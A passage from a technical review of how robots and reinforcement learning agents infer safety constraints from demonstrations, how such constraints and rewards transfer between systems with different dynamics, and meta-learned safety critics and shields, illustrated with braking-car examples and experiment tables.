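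The list can also wrongly include safe cells when the assumptions behind it fail. For continuous motion, the proof requires that no cell contain both safe and forbidden states, and that the program check every cell a path crosses. The experiments did not enforce the second requirement, and in one of them, with a simulated car, the list included some safe cells. Imperfect experts cause a similar problem. If a demonstration has a cost of 110 and could be up to 10 per cent worse than the best safe route, only paths with a cost below 100 are certain to break the constraint. A path with a cost of 105 may be a safe one that the expert overlooked.

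Chou and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that its grid makes it hard to use on complex robots. Kim and colleagues add that nobody could evenly sample the lower-cost paths for a robot with 30 state variables over 1,000 steps. When they tried the approach on the ant's position constraint, its error was 0.311, compared with almost zero for their own method. But they had replaced the original sampling with a different search, so the result is weak evidence of how the original would have performed.

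*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* applies the same idea without the grid. It learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates the results. When a simulated result beats the expert's, a neural network learns to treat the states along the way as forbidden. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.707. The main competing method, which also learned from recordings that could contain violations, reached 0.425. However, the network learns from the average over each simulated stretch, although only one state in it has to be forbidden. The method therefore loses the careful identification of forbidden states that made the original list trustworthy,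 and it can mark safe states as forbidden.

### Permitting only mixtures of what experts did

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method by Lindner and colleagues, takes the opposite default and forbids any policy unless the demonstrations show that it must be safe. It describes each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for a few features, such as seconds spent speeding and seconds spent too close to the car ahead, and permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. Constructing this safe set requires neither the experts' rewards nor a model of the dynamics.

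Suppose one driver averages 4 seconds of speeding per trip and no tailgating, and another averages 4 seconds of tailgating and no speeding. If the unknown constraint is a limit on some weighted sum of the two averages, and both drivers respect it, then a driver who averages 2 seconds of each must respect it too. The same argument applies to any number of features, demonstrations and linear limits, so the method's safety guarantee carries over to new rewards. The guarantee does not require the experts to be optimal.

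However, a driver who never speeds or tailgates falls outside the permitted set. People know that less speeding is safer, but the demonstrations alone are also consistent with a rule that the two totals must add up to at least 4. Lindner and colleagues prove that their set is the largest one that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. For any policy outside it, some linear limit would allow every demonstration but exclude that policy. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the result as a pessimistic, worst-case constraint. The method can also miss a danger that the chosen features leave out. If the only features were speeding and tailgating, it would put no limit on how closely a car may pass a cyclist.

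Kim and colleagues object that such an agent can only replay what experts have done, so it may perform very badly on a new task. They are right when every state-action pair has its own feature, because a policy's feature totals then determine which states it visits and which actions it takes there. The objection is weaker when there are only a few features, because a car can take a road that no expert took and still have permitted totals.

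The driving experiment that exposed the weakness of learned penalties also tested this. Lindner and colleagues inferred a permitted set from the turning cars and found that the car going straight on drove safely when held to it. If the method finds no policy inside the set, the car stands still, which avoids violations but leaves the task undone. Unlike the AntMaze experiment, this one tested a task that the demonstrations did not include, although the junction and the features stayed the same.

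## How an inferred constraint depends on the system that taught it

An expert's caution partly reflects the expert's own equipment. A driver with weak brakes slows down early when approaching a wall, and an observer who sees only the driving cannot tell how much of the driver's distance from the wall is due to the brakes. This ambiguity is a problem only when the inferred constraint is applied to a different car.

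The braking car from earlier needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. A careful driver never touches the wall and is never 6 m from it at 10 m/s, because a crash would then be certain. No safe demonstration includes either kind of state, although only touching the wall belongs to the failure set.

### Why demonstrations point to the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues proved this observation. Suppose one expert maximises reward while avoiding only the wall (the failure set), and another avoids the whole unsafe set, which contains the wall and every other state from which a crash is certain. The first expert must avoid those other states too, since entering one would lead to a crash. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies and have the same best policies, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

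So far this shows only that both constraints fit the data. Qadri and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning returns the larger one. In their proof, an expert who obeys the constraint and a learner who ignores it both maximise reward plus a bonus for random actions. A classifier then compares the states they visit. Its best possible score for a state s is

log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

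where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in s. If the learner spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the expert 0.5 per cent, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite and the state counts as forbidden. The randomness bonus makes the learner visit every state occasionally, and makes the expert visit every state outside the unsafe set. The infinite scores therefore cover exactly the unsafe set.

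The proof assumes an absolute ban, exact visit frequencies and a classifier that can represent any function of the state. Qadri and colleagues call their assumptions fairly mild but concede that an expert who visits every safe state is hard to find in practice. Pooling demonstrations from many tasks helps if all the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Even then, the inferred constraint forbids safe places that no expert can reach, such as the ground behind the wall.

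The inferred set can also be too small. The unsafe set accounts for the worst possible disturbance, but an expert who meets only ordinary wind may pass through an unsafe state unharmed. The demonstration would then make that state appear permitted.

### The test with agile and non-agile cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The car moves forward at a default speed of 0.6. The controls can raise or lower this speed by up to 1.5 in the agile version and up to 0.7 in the non-agile version, and the same limits apply to the turning rate. A disturbance of up to 0.6 along each axis also pushes the car.

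The unsafe sets differ because the two cars can reverse at different speeds. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the wind's strongest diagonal push of about 0.85, so it can always back away from an obstacle straight ahead. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away early, and its unsafe set therefore extends well beyond the obstacle.

For each version, the researchers trained experts who knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations and separately computed the true unsafe set from the dynamics. Maps of the inferred constraints resembled the computed unsafe sets, and the non-agile car's constraint was larger, although the obstacle was the same. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space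 that the experts rarely visited. The researchers label their accuracy scores as a comparison with the failure set but cite them as evidence that the constraints match the unsafe set, so the maps are the clearer evidence.

For the agile car, the unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which made it look as if the methods recovered the failure set. This may also be why the ant's constraint worked so well on other robots in Anwar and colleagues' test. A walking robot that can stop within a short distance has an unsafe set that barely extends beyond the forbidden line.

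### Moving a rule between two cars

Qadri and colleagues did not train a policy for one car under a constraint inferred from the other. They analysed this kind of transfer mathematically, and two braking cars show what is at stake. The first car brakes at 5 m/s², as before. The second brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. Ideal demonstrations would teach these rules:

- first car: never be closer to the wall than v²/10 metres
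- second car: never be closer to the wall than v²/5 metres

Suppose the second car uses the first car's rule as a last-moment filter, which doesn't change the driving policy's actions until the car reaches the edge of the forbidden region and then applies full braking. At 10 m/s, the filter starts braking 10 m from the wall, but the second car needs 20 m to stop. It reaches the wall at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) = √50, or about 7 m/s.

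A planner that models the weaker brakes can use the same rule safely, because it considers whole paths and rejects any that break the rule anywhere. If the second car starts to brake 20 m from the wall, it is still doing 7 m/s when it is 10 m away. The rule requires only 5 m at that speed, and the car continues to satisfy it until it stops at the wall. If the car starts braking any later, it will eventually break the rule, so the planner finds the correct braking point.

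However, the planner has to look far enough ahead. The second car takes four seconds to stop. Using the borrowed rule, a planner that looks only two seconds ahead would not start braking until the car was 17.5 m from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 3.5 m/s. Given only the position of the wall, the same planner would start braking at 15 m, and the car would hit at 5 m/s. The borrowed rule therefore helps a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead, even though the rule came from a car with better brakes.

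Qadri and colleagues analysed only the use of constraints in planning. They conclude that a constraint inferred from an ideally agile system is the failure set itself, so it causes no unnecessary caution on a less agile system. If the source system is only moderately agile, they expect too much caution, because the planner adds its own safety margin to the demonstrator's. This does not happen with the braking cars because the required distance shrinks as the car slows down. If the rule required 10 m at every speed, the second car would have to start braking 30 m from the wall.

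In the other direction, the second car's rule makes the first car brake at 20 m when 10 m would be enough, which keeps it off 10 m of road that it could safely use at that speed. The rule can even make a task look impossible. If the first car starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it can stop with 5 m to spare, but under the rule a crash is already certain, so a constrained learning algorithm can't find any plan that satisfies the constraint.

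Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee does not cover the second car's late braking, because maintaining speed when 20 m from the wall is a mistake only in that car. They also prove that if both tasks have the same true constraint and similar dynamics, a well-inferred cost sacrifices little reward in the target task. That result limits unnecessary caution but does not rule out reacting too late.

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that differences between training and deployment dynamics can cause unsafe movements. During training, its method adds an opponent that disturbs the agent to imitate errors in the assumed dynamics. The agent has to stay safe despite the disturbances, and the constraint model adjusts until the resulting behaviour matches the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues note that this approach covers only a predefined,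 limited range of dynamics. A range that included both sets of brakes would make the second car safer but also make the first car brake earlier than necessary.

### The matching problem for rewards

There is more theory on how inferred rewards transfer to new dynamics than on how inferred constraints do. The problem is similar, because one demonstrator can't show whether an action is valuable in itself or only because of where it leads.

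Suppose a driver at a fork turns the wheel to the right and reaches a charger. A reward of 1 for being at the charger explains this, but so does the same reward for turning the wheel to the right. In a target car with reversed steering, the first reward still leads the driver to the charger, while the second leads the driver away from it.

In general, anyone can replace a reward r with

r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

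without changing the best policy, where η is any function of the state. This replacement is called potential shaping. Whatever the formula subtracts at one step it adds back at the next, so every route from a given start gains the same total. But the average E over next states uses the demonstrator's dynamics. When the dynamics change, the terms no longer cancel and some routes gain more than others.

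*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies the case where the constraint is known and the reward is not. For experts whose choices are partly random, it proves that an inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. Observing one expert cannot in general determine the reward that closely, because η adds a free number for every state. The paper's test grid has 36 cells and four moves, so the reward consists of 144 numbers. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves 36 free numbers, only one of which is the harmless constant.

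When a constraint limits the expert's behaviour, even less can be learned about the reward from the demonstrations. In one example from the paper, an expert chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2 and would take the better one 88 per cent of the time, but a constraint caps that rate at 75 per cent. Any value above about 1.1 for the better action produces the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the value is 2 or 20. Someone who ignored the constraint would infer about 1.1, and an agent with that reward would choose the better action too rarely once the cap was removed.

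One solution is to assume that the reward depends on a few known features. One expert is then enough to identify the reward, provided that no combination of these features can reproduce potential shaping or the safety cost. Designers who know the dynamics can check this condition in advance.

### When two systems are enough

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics also reduces the ambiguity. In the fork example, a driver with reversed steering turns the wheel left to reach the charger, which rules out a reward for turning it right. Perfect knowledge of both experts' policies can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

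*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a slight difference between the source systems is not enough to learn a transferable reward when there are only finitely many demonstrations. In its example, the two source systems pass the older mathematical test for being different enough, but the agent's actions have no effect in one and almost none in the other. The experts would therefore behave in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behavior of both nearly perfectly. An agent trained on this reversed reward does badly in a third system where its actions matter.

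They therefore measure how different the systems are. Each system leaves a set of changes to the reward that its expert cannot reveal, and θ is the angle between two such sets, ignoring the constant they always share. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new system is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η is now a constant rather than the shaping function, and σ is another constant of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this limit about 91 times as large. The constants can also be enormous. For the usual randomness bonus, with four actions and a discount of 0.9, a single factor in the limit is 4¹², or about 17 million. The theorem shows what makes systems informative, but it doesn't give a practical number of demonstrations.

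Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested the reward with a south wind, and again with no wind but with the action labels shifted. Transfer improved as the source winds grew stronger and the two experts' environments became less alike. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to sufficiently similar dynamics if a small error is acceptable.

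Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which systems an expert should demonstrate on when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first uses all the available systems in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the system whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the initial phase, the loss across the available systems shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of systems. On a new system, some error may remain however many demonstrations are collected, because none of the available systems reveals the relevant part of the reward.

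The choice of systems mattered most when some resembled each other and others did not. After 100 demonstrations on a set of this kind, Villin and colleagues tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 unseen systems:

| How they chose the source systems | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Most informative system from the start | 0.126 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 0.136 |
| Each in turn throughout | 0.196 |
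| One system only | 0.244 |

The method performed best without the initial phase that the guarantee requires. In a set of 100 mazes, this version needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same value. All these tests used small environments with exactly computed policies. Choosing between source systems didn't help when they revealed the same information.

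These findings about two systems concern rewards, so they don't show that two systems are enough to recover a failure set. The example of the two braking cars shows that two may not be enough.

### Taking the dynamics out of the constraint

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. They expect this intersection to approximate the failure set, but have not tested this. For the two cars at 10 m/s, the intersection is the 10 m that the first car's rule already requires. Adding a third car with brakes of 10 m/s² reduces it to 5 m. Because each car's unsafe set contains those of all cars with better brakes, the intersection is that of the car with the best brakes, and demonstrations from the other cars don't change it.

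The method can gain more from systems that escape danger in different ways, such as a car that can only brake and one that can only steer. The intersection still includes every state from which none of the demonstrators could escape, so it comes close to the failure set only if, in almost any situation, at least one of them can escape.

Intersection also changes the effect of learning errors. It removes false prohibitions that come from a single system, whereas the maximum that Kim and colleagues took across tasks kept them all. But if any one constraint misses a danger, the intersection misses it too. If five constraints each miss a given danger 5 per cent of the time, independently, the intersection misses it about 23 per cent of the time. The intersection is also meant to leave out the extra braking distance that weaker systems need, so it is unsuitable as a last-moment filter for them.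 To build such a filter, the designer first has to work out the target system's own unsafe set.

The other suggestion from Qadri and colleagues is to learn the constraint on features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the only input is the distance to the wall, and the driver sometimes parks 10 cm away, the demonstrations show that every distance down to 10 cm is allowed, so the learned constraint no longer includes the 10 m braking distance. But if the driver never comes within 10 m at any speed, the learned constraint forbids coming within 10 m even when the car is moving slowly. Without speed as an input, the constraint also could not represent a real speed limit.

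A feature can be independent of location but still depend on the robot. The slope limit that Chou and colleagues inferred applies to other hills, but a robot with smoother tyres would slip on a gentler slope. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists traversable slope among the limits that robots must not share, along with stopping distance, footprint and joint limits. In its design, robots share the learned prediction model, but each has a separate module for these limits.

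Qadri and colleagues add the condition that the target system must be able to match the expert's behaviour on the chosen features. The condition fails if the features are too detailed. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), which concerns inferred rewards rather than constraints, proves that a learner with different dynamics cannot match how often the expert uses each state-action pair. For example, the second car can match the first car's final parking distance, but not its speed at every point on the way.

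It also helps to model the demonstrator's dynamics explicitly. If the algorithm models the second car's weak brakes, the wall alone can explain why the driver brakes at 20 m. If it mistakenly uses the first car's brakes, the driver seems to give up 10 m of fast driving for no reason, and the algorithm may infer a ban that doesn't exist. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* learns the dynamics from the demonstrations, and errors in a model learned this way can carry over into the constraint.

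If designers can state the failure set directly, they can use it to compute a new unsafe set for each machine. *AnySafe* does something similar in a learned world model, using a failure set that the user specifies at run time. But even the failure set can depend on the robot's body. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) counts a robot as having failed once it comes within a fixed margin of the obstacle, before any contact. A margin that suits a narrow robot may be too small for a wide one.

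Tabbara and colleagues based their shared safety critic on the hypothesis that robots share most of the reasoning about a constraint but need different actions to satisfy it. They acknowledge that collision rates remained relatively high even with the critic and that the method has no formal guarantee. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, similarly predicts that general rules such as avoiding people will transfer more readily than physical limits. A rule to treat fragile objects carefully may suit any robot, but how hard a robot can safely grip a glass depends on how soft its gripper is and what its touch sensors can detect.

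## Risk estimates that adapt quickly to new dynamics

A designer can work out a machine's unsafe set from its failure set if the dynamics are known, but often nobody knows the dynamics exactly. A joint can wear out or a battery can weaken, and the machine's sensors show nothing unusual until a movement goes wrong. A safety critic trained before the change then gives wrong scores, and training a new one from scratch would cause many more failures. Researchers have therefore tried to build risk estimates that need only a little data from the changed machine.

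### One step of meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model over many tasks so that it adapts to a new one from little data. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used version known as MAML. It learns a starting point θ for the model's parameters. For each training task i, with loss Lᵢ, it takes a trial gradient step of size α. It then improves the starting point according to the losses after those steps:

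θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

From 10 m/s, the first braking car in the previous section needs 10 m to stop and the second needs 20 m. Suppose a model predicts the stopping distance as 15 + w·u, where training can change both w and u, and its loss is the squared error. When u is 0, the model predicts 15 m for both cars, whatever the value of w. This is the best single prediction for the two cars, so ordinary training on the pooled data would not change w.

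Suppose w and α are both 0.5. For the first car, the prediction is 5 m too long, so the slope of the loss with respect to u is 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 5. The trial step moves u to −2.5, which changes the prediction to 13.75 m. For the second car, the same calculation gives 16.25 m, so both predictions are still off by 3.75 m. The slope of the summed losses after the trial steps, with respect to the original w, is −75. With β = 0.004, the outer update raises w to 0.8, and one trial step then gives 11.8 m for the first car and 18.2 m for the second. Further updates bring w to 1, where a single step gives exactly 10 m and 20 m. The model's first guess stays at 15 m throughout, and only its response to new data improves.

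The slope of −75 includes w's effect on the trial step, which requires second derivatives to calculate. Leaving these out gives −37.5, a smaller correction in the same direction. In an image-recognition test, Finn and colleagues found that this shortcut made the network computation about a third faster and barely changed the accuracy.

They also compared MAML with ordinary pretraining on sine waves of different amplitudes and phases. The pretrained network had seen contradictory outputs for the same input and could not fit a new wave from a few points. The MAML network adapted from five points and could predict one half of the wave even when all its data came from the other half. With simulated robots, pretraining one policy on all the tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

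### Learning from accidents on other machines

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, applied MAML to the safety critic of Recovery RL, the method that hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is too high. Their source environments share the same states, actions and failure set but have different dynamics, so the unsafe set varies. The method learns from recorded data, such as accident logs from earlier robots, and has three phases:

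1. **Meta-training.** Each round draws five source datasets and takes one trial step on each to improve the critic's risk scores. It then adjusts the starting point to reduce the errors that remain after those steps.
2. **Adaptation.** The critic takes 100 to 500 ordinary gradient steps on a dataset from the target environment, which is 10 to 100 times smaller than each source dataset. The recovery policy also trains on these data, without meta-learning.
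3. **Use.** The agent learns its task in the target environment under the protection of the critic and recovery policy, which both keep learning from its experience.

The first two phases use failure labels but no task reward, so the designer does not need to know what the robot will do in the target environment. With the default discount of 0.8 and threshold of 0.1, an accurate critic would block actions that make failure certain within ten steps.

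MESA's critic starts out pessimistic. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to its data consisting largely of violations, but by their own counts violations made up only 3.5 per cent of the source steps for one robot and 28 per cent for another. Their other explanation, that the data came from a random or partly trained policy, is more convincing. Such a policy inflates the risk estimates, as happened with SQRL's critic early in training. The inflated estimates protect the agent at first and should fall as the critic learns from the agent's own behaviour. SQRL froze its critic, so it lacked this correction.

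A critic trained on pooled data has the same problem as the network trained on contradictory sine waves. In a maze whose gaps moved between environments, driving forward at a given spot led through a gap in one environment and into a wall in another. The pooled critic learned an average of the two, and needed many more gradient steps than MESA's critic to locate the gaps in a new maze. Part of the difference may come from the step size used for adaptation, which in the main experiments was 0.001 for MESA and 0.0003 for the pooled critic.

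### Five environments, and where the gain was small

Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated environments, with five training runs for each method. In the two navigation tasks, an agent had to avoid walls even though its response to the controls had changed. In the cart task, it had to balance a pole longer than any in the source data. The other two tasks used walking robots, a cheetah and an ant, that had each lost power in one joint. A violation occurred when the cheetah's head or the ant's torso touched the ground.

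| Environment | Steps per source dataset | Steps in target dataset | Violations while learning the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 10,000 | about 100 | Slightly fewer than with the pooled critic |
| Navigation 2 | 10,000 | about 200 | Slightly fewer than with the pooled critic |
| Cart and pole | 20,000 | 1,000 | Similar to the other methods |
| Cheetah | 400,000 | 40,000 | Clearly fewer than with the pooled critic |
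| Ant | 400,000 | 40,000 | Clearly fewer than with the pooled critic |

At best, MESA halved violations while performing about as well on the task. The comparison methods were an agent with no safety mechanism, Recovery RL trained only on the target dataset, the pooled critic, and two versions of CARL, an earlier method that learns models of the dynamics and plans cautiously where they are uncertain. CARL did best in the first navigation task. It also had few violations with the walking robots, but only because it made little progress.

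Luo and colleagues suggest that the gain in navigation was small because the change in dynamics hardly altered which behaviour was safe, especially in the second task. A risk estimate averaged over the source environments would then be nearly right for the target too. A disabled joint changes which movements make a walking robot fall, so the average is misleading. The gain was largest with the walking robots, even though there were only four source datasets for the cheetah and three for the ant.

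They also tested cheetahs whose joints kept 50 to 95 per cent of their power, after meta-training only on complete joint failures. MESA again had fewer constraint violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better.

These comparisons count only violations in the third phase. The target datasets already contained 15 violations for the first navigation task, about 2,400 for the cheetah and 11,200 for the ant. Episodes continued after a violation during data collection, so one fall could account for many of these. Using data from past accidents adds no harm, but if the data has to be collected for training, its violations should be included in the total. For the cheetah, a quarter of the target dataset, or ten episodes, worked almost as well as all of it, but the critic was noticeably less accurate with an eighth.

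### Estimating the dynamics during use

Gradient steps may be too slow or unreliable for a robot that is already moving. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applied MAML with a cost penalty to policies instead of critics, and the method failed to adapt safely in any of the paper's environments.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, keep the networks fixed and estimate only a few numbers. Their model predicts the next state as

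b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The functions g are networks trained in advance on recorded data, and the coefficients b describe the current dynamics. As the robot moves, the program fits the coefficients to its recent steps by least squares, which takes little computation. For a braking car, one coefficient might describe how much speed the car loses for a given pressure on the pedal, so a few gentle stops would reveal weak brakes before an emergency.

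A shield uses these predictions to check the policy's proposed actions. It allows for prediction error through conformal prediction, which sets a margin that only a chosen share of recent errors exceeded, here 2 per cent. If the margin is 5 cm for the robot's position and 5 cm for the obstacle's, an action passes only if the predicted gap between them is more than 10 cm. If no proposed action passes, the shield picks the one with the largest predicted gap.

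Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε reflects how often the shield cannot find a safe action. If δ is 2 per cent and ε is 5 per cent, the limit is 6.9 per cent. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer stretches. For a car that makes ten decisions a second and needs two seconds to stop, that is far too short, so ε would be high and the guarantee weak.

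Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. They tested the combination with two kinds of robot on four Safety Gym tasks with unfamiliar gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia. It consistently balanced reward and violations well, even though the competing methods received the true values of the hidden parameters. Those with similarly few violations earned less reward. Each method had only three training runs, and the model needed a million recorded steps beforehand.

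### When safety depends on what the agent knows

A single best estimate of the dynamics leaves out how certain it is. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, therefore define safety over pairs (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the agent's belief, a probability for each task it might be facing. They call the set of such pairs the information space. Their safety value Q(s, b, a) is the probability that the agent never violates the constraint if it takes action a and then follows its policy. A high value means safety here, whereas a high score from a safety critic means danger. For the safest possible policy, the value satisfies the Bellman equation

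Q(s, b, a) = g(s) · Σ P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′),  with V(s, b) = maxₐ Q(s, b, a)

The factor g(s) is 0 if the agent is violating the constraint now and 1 otherwise. The sum is over every possible next observation o, which includes the new state s′. Bayes' rule updates the belief b to b′, raising the probability of the tasks that made the observation likely.

Suppose a car on a wide road is approaching a narrow left-hand bend and cannot stop before it. Its steering is either normal or reversed, with equal probability. A driver who knows which can safely drive straight on and then turn the wheel the right way at the bend, so averaging the values of driving straight in the two known cases gives 1. But an uncertain driver learns nothing about the steering by driving straight and has to guess at the bend, so the true value is 0.5.

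Ignoring what the agent will learn can also make an action look too dangerous. Suppose the driver first turns the wheel slightly while the road is still wide. If the driver then follows a fixed plan at the bend, such as turning the wheel left, the car is safe only if the steering is normal, so the value is again 0.5. But the car's response to that small turn shows the driver which way the steering works, and therefore which way to turn at the bend, so the value is actually 1. However, an action's value under uncertainty can never exceed the average of its values in the known tasks, because a driver who knows the task could always behave like one who doesn't.

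The equation needs a small change before an algorithm can learn from it. For a car that is parked safely for good, it says only that V equals V, which is true of any number. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount:

Q(s, b, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · g(s) · Σ P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′)

For the parked car this becomes V = 1 − γ + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. The discounted value is the probability of avoiding a violation before the episode ends, if it ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. This value equals one minus the discounted chance of failure that a conventional safety critic estimates, so when γ is low, it can also miss danger that develops slowly.

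The practical algorithm, ISDAC, has one policy for reward and another for safety. When the reward policy's action has a safety value below 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance, the safety policy's action replaces it. An encoder network summarises the agent's experience as a probability distribution over possible task descriptions, and the critic receives one sample from it. A single sample does not show how uncertain the agent is. The training rule also uses the same sample for the next state, so it leaves out what the agent would learn in between. In the steering example, a sample representing normal steering could make driving straight on look safe.

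Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on a simulated cheetah with a speed limit. The cheetah had to run forwards or backwards in one test and match an unknown target speed, sometimes above the limit, in the other. Over three training runs, ISDAC had almost no violations and earned competitive rewards. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method that also infers the task from experience, often broke the limit. Adding a Lagrangian constraint to PEARL reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero.

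However, the tasks within each test differed only in their rewards. The cheetah's body and the speed limit stayed the same, so the task did not affect which actions were safe. The experiments support the filter and applying a limit at every step, but they do not test the main idea, that safety depends on the agent's belief.

### A prior over constraints

Sometimes the constraint itself changes. Liu and colleagues give the example of motorway merging, where the right distance between vehicles depends on the weather, speed and traffic. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) use demonstrations from many such tasks to learn what constraints and rewards are usually like, then infer those of a new task from a single demonstration. The experts can obey different constraints, unlike the experts in Kim and colleagues' shared-constraint game, but the dynamics are the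 same in every task.

The method learns a starting point θ for the reward and a prior ω for the cost. On a new task, the reward takes one MAML step from θ. The cost parameters η then minimise

G(η) + (λ/2) · ‖η − ω‖²

G measures how poorly the cost explains the demonstration, and λ sets the weight of the prior. For example, if G = (η − 4)², the demonstration alone would give η = 4. With a prior of 1, the result is η = 2.5 when λ is 2 and η = 1.3 when λ is 18. Meta-training adjusts θ and ω so that the adapted reward and cost predict further demonstrations from each training task.

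Liu and Zhu prove that the adapted model predicts the new expert nearly as well as the best possible model if the new expert behaves much like the training experts. Apart from constants, the gap is at most

ε + (1/m) · Σ d(μᵢ, μ_new) + d(μ̄, μ_new)

where ε is the error left after meta-training, m is the number of training tasks, and μ records how often an expert uses each state-action pair. μ̄ is the average over the training experts, and d adds up the differences between two such records. For reward and cost functions that are linear in known features, the same limit applies to the differences in total reward and cost.

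More training tasks do not necessarily shrink this limit. Suppose half the training experts always use the left corridor and half always use the right, while the new expert uses each half the time. The average μ̄ matches the new expert exactly, but each training expert differs from the new expert by 1, so the middle term stays at 1 however many experts there are. Varied experts help identify a constraint they all share, as the multi-task experiments showed, but here they weaken the guarantee.

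Liu and Zhu ran four experiments, each with 50 training tasks and ten test tasks. A drone had to fly around an obstacle, and three simulated robots had to hold a target speed while keeping their posture within a limit. The table gives the violation rate in per cent after one demonstration of each test task.

| Experiment | Learned priors | No priors | Pooled pretraining | Prior for the reward only |
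|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 | 16 | 11 | 33 |
| Swimmer | 4 | 22 | 16 | 35 |
| Cheetah | 3 | 28 | 20 | 31 |
| Walker | 0 | 26 | 22 | 42 |

In simulation, the drone reached its goal without a collision in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent after pooled pretraining. Liu and Zhu also trained the policy in simulation, then ran it on a physical drone.

A single flight path gives little information about where an obstacle is, so most of the information must have come from the prior. The obstacle was always the same size and in the same band between the start and the goal, which left mainly its sideways position to infer. If a new room had its obstacle outside that band, the prior would favor the wrong location, and a single demonstration might not be enough to correct it.

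## Policies that stay safe while adapting to a new task

MESA, the safety critic that Luo and colleagues trained with meta-learning, reduced violations on changed robots but did not rule them out. Other researchers have tried to prove that a policy will respect a cost limit while it adapts. Their guarantees differ in which policies they cover. Suppose the limit is 10 in two tasks, and an agent tries three policies in each:

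| | Expected cost of first policy | Expected cost of second policy | Expected cost of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Task B | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The final policies have an average cost of 9, so the agent is safe on average over tasks, even though its final policy in task B exceeds the limit. In task A the final policy is safe, but the agent exceeded the limit before reaching it. Anytime safety, the strongest of these guarantees, would require every cost in the table to be 10 or lower.

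Even anytime safety usually limits only the expected cost. Li and colleagues criticise earlier safe meta-learning methods for this, because an agent can still enter forbidden states.

The agent knows least about a new task when it tries its first policy. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that PEARL and many similar methods do not explicitly consider the safety of that policy. They trained PEARL both for safety before adaptation and for performance after it, which made the starting policy significantly safer in three simulated robot and driving problems.

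### Safety on average over tasks

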